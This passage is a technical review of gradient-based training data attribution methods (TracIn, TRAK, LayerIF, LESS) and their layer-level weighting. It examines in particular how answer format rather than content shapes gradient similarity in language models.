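
The learned weights may partly correct for differences in gradient scale, rather than only reflect which layers matter. TracIn uses raw gradients, so a parameter group whose gradients are ten times larger contributes a hundred times as much to the sum. A low learned weight may only offset this difference. The results for ResNet-18 fit this explanation. Learned weights improved TracIn much more than TRAK, whose curvature correction already removes some differences in scale, and the two methods then performed almost equally. Comparing the learned weights with simply dividing each group's gradients by their typical size would show how much the learning adds.

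Li and colleagues argue that the pattern is an intrinsic property of the model, because it was similar across three image collections and two tracing methods. The average cosine similarity was 0.689 between the lists of datamodeling scores by group and 0.845 between the lists of learned weights. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the learned weights can't be negative, and even two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Shuffling the groups in one list would give the right baseline, which depends on how much the weights vary.

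Transferring the weights between sets of images is a better test. Weights learned on images from the anime series *Naruto* improved all five tracing methods over equal weights when used to trace the paintings. Weights learned on the paintings also improved all five methods on the *Naruto* images, and did about as well as weights learned on those images. This is good evidence for a stable pattern within one model, Stable Diffusion, with the same kind of fine-tuning in both cases. The experiment doesn't show whether the pattern comes from the architecture or from what the model had learned.

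### Choosing a few components

We could also keep the gradients of a few components and discard the rest, instead of weighting every group. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tried this with an OLMo language model of 1.2 billion parameters, divided into 113 weight matrices. To test it without retraining, they had another language model paraphrase 988 of the prompts and answers used to fine-tune OLMo. They then checked whether each paraphrase's gradient was closer to the gradient of its original than to those of four other examples with similar wording.

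The full gradient found the original 99.3% of the time, and most single matrices did almost as well. In a harder version, OLMo generated its own answer to each paraphrased prompt, and the full gradient's accuracy fell to 21.8%, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing. The most useful kinds of matrix averaged about 26%, while the value matrices in the attention layers averaged 19.8%.

The researchers next added matrices one at a time, each time choosing the one that raised accuracy most. A small selection reached 99.8% accuracy in the easy version and about 36% in the hard one. Randomly projecting the whole gradient preserved its similarities almost perfectly, but accuracy remained poor.

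In the easy version, the selection leads by about five of the 988 examples. The larger gain in the hard version is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the search maximised accuracy on what appear to be the same examples used to report it. If all 113 matrices were useless, the best one would reach only about 23% by chance, but each further step of the search could fit more noise. Chance is still unlikely to explain all of the rise to 36%. Choosing the matrices on half of the examples and testing them on the other half would remove this bias without requiring new gradients.

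### Influence within one layer

Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *LayerIF*, use influence functions to assess each layer of a network, where a layer is a whole Transformer block. For each layer, they score every training example by its effect on the validation loss through that layer, using only the layer's gradients and second derivatives. They add up the positive scores and interpret a high total as a sign that the layer is undertrained.

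Treating a layer separately leaves out how layers adjust to each other. In the earlier three-example model, removing the example with inputs (0, 1) changed w₁ even though that example had no gradient for w₁, and this method would miss that change.

The meaning of the totals is also unclear. By the earlier derivation, giving more weight to an example with a positive score in Askari and colleagues' formula lowers the validation loss. They call positive scores harmful in one passage and negative scores harmful in another. They describe layers with low totals as well trained, but say they prune such layers more heavily.

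They report two gains in accuracy with Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, language models with about 7 billion parameters. Using the scores to decide how many small trainable modules to add to each layer improved accuracy by 1.61% over the best competing method. Using them to decide how much of each layer to prune improved accuracy by 0.90%. These gains suggest that the scores contain some useful information about layers, but a score can help with such decisions without measuring how well a layer is trained.

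### Tracing the data and producing the behaviour

A layer whose gradients trace data well need not be the layer that produces the behaviour. Since a linear layer's gradient for one token is error times input, the product of two such gradients is

(similarity of the errors) × (similarity of the inputs),

where similarity means the dot product. The layer's own weights don't appear in this formula. They affect it only indirectly, through the signals elsewhere in the network. A layer traces data well if the signals passing through it are similar for related examples and different for unrelated ones.

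The two-weight model with weights (2, 0) shows how far tracing and removal can disagree. Suppose we want to trace its output on inputs (1, 1) with target 3, and there are two training examples, also with target 3, whose inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The gradient for w₁ is −1 on the traced example and on both training examples, so it can't be used to distinguish the two. The gradient for w₂ is −1 on the traced example and the first training example but 0 on the second, so it can be used to pick out the first as the better match. But removing w₂ wouldn't change the output, because w₂ is already zero and w₁ produces the whole output.

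The attention values in OLMo are probably a real example of the opposite case. Their gradients were useless for tracing the model's own answers, but an attention layer builds its output from the values. Setting the matrix that computes them to zero would make the layer's output zero, whatever the queries and keys were. Poor tracing is therefore weak evidence about what removal would do. Researchers could test how the two are related by removing the groups of parameters that trace best and worst, matched for size, and comparing the damage to the behaviour.

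### Similar answers with similar gradients

In language models, gradients can also be distinctive merely because of the form of the answer, which may affect them more than its subject does. Form and subject are usually correlated. For instance, tests of factual knowledge often use multiple-choice questions.

*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* separates them by rewriting the same questions in different answer formats. The researchers took five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer programs, and put each into seven formats of three classes. Two formats ask for a judgment such as "True" or "Yes", four ask for one of four labelled options, and one asks for an answer in JSON, a structured data format. The researchers used 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets. They left out the gradients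 of the tables that convert between words and internal signals, so that two answers could not look alike just because they shared a word.

For each pair of datasets, they averaged the cosine similarity between the gradients of examples in one and examples in the other. To correct for noise, they divided this average by the geometric mean of the average similarities within each dataset. For example, if the average similarity is 0.25 within each dataset and 0.1 across the two, the corrected similarity is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4.

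| What the two datasets share | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|
| Class of answer format, but not the benchmark | About 0.4 |
| Benchmark, but not the class of answer format | About 0 |
| Neither | −0.001 on average |

The first two results held for eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The gap was present from early in pretraining to the finished models. A mathematics question and a trivia question therefore had similar gradients if both asked for a letter, while two versions of the same mathematics question had unrelated gradients if one asked for a letter and the other for "True" or "False".

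Gradients may still contain information about content, because the measurement averages over all pairs of examples and so detects only a direction that a whole dataset shares. Hinterleitner and colleagues used gradients to match paraphrases to their originals almost every time, even though form could seldom have distinguished the candidates. But their accuracy fell nearly to chance when the model answered in its own words, which suggests that the gradient depends more on the exact wording of an answer than on its meaning.

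The form of an answer also affects which training examples gradient-based methods select. LESS selects fine-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target benchmark. For each of three targets, it selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, and each selection favoured answers in the same form as the target's. For a multiple-choice target, answers consisting of a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool, but they still made up only about 3% of the selection, up from 0.9% of the pool. Reasoned answers were 2.4 times as common for a target that requires written reasoning, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for a target with short answers.

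The researchers acknowledge that examples in the right format can raise benchmark scores, so LESS may be correct about influence, but the examples it selects don't necessarily teach the skill the benchmark tests. A readout of parameters can go wrong in the same way. If every example in the selection set asks for a letter as its answer, the highest-scoring parameters may be the ones that produce letters. A good selection set should show the behaviour in several answer formats, and the controls should use the same formats without showing the behaviour.

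Learned weights might reduce the problem. Li and colleagues tested this on generated images that combined a Pokémon character, an artistic style and a background. For characters that had not been used to learn the weights, 19.4% of the ten highest-ranked training images showed the right character when the weights were equal. Weights learned for characters raised this to 50.6% but lowered the share with the right style from 61.8% to 30.6%. Any image of the right character counted as correct, so the test measured resemblance, not the effect of retraining. It does show that gradients from different layers can favour subject or style. The same approach would help with answer formats only if form and content affect different layers of a language model, because one weight per layer can't separate them within a layer.
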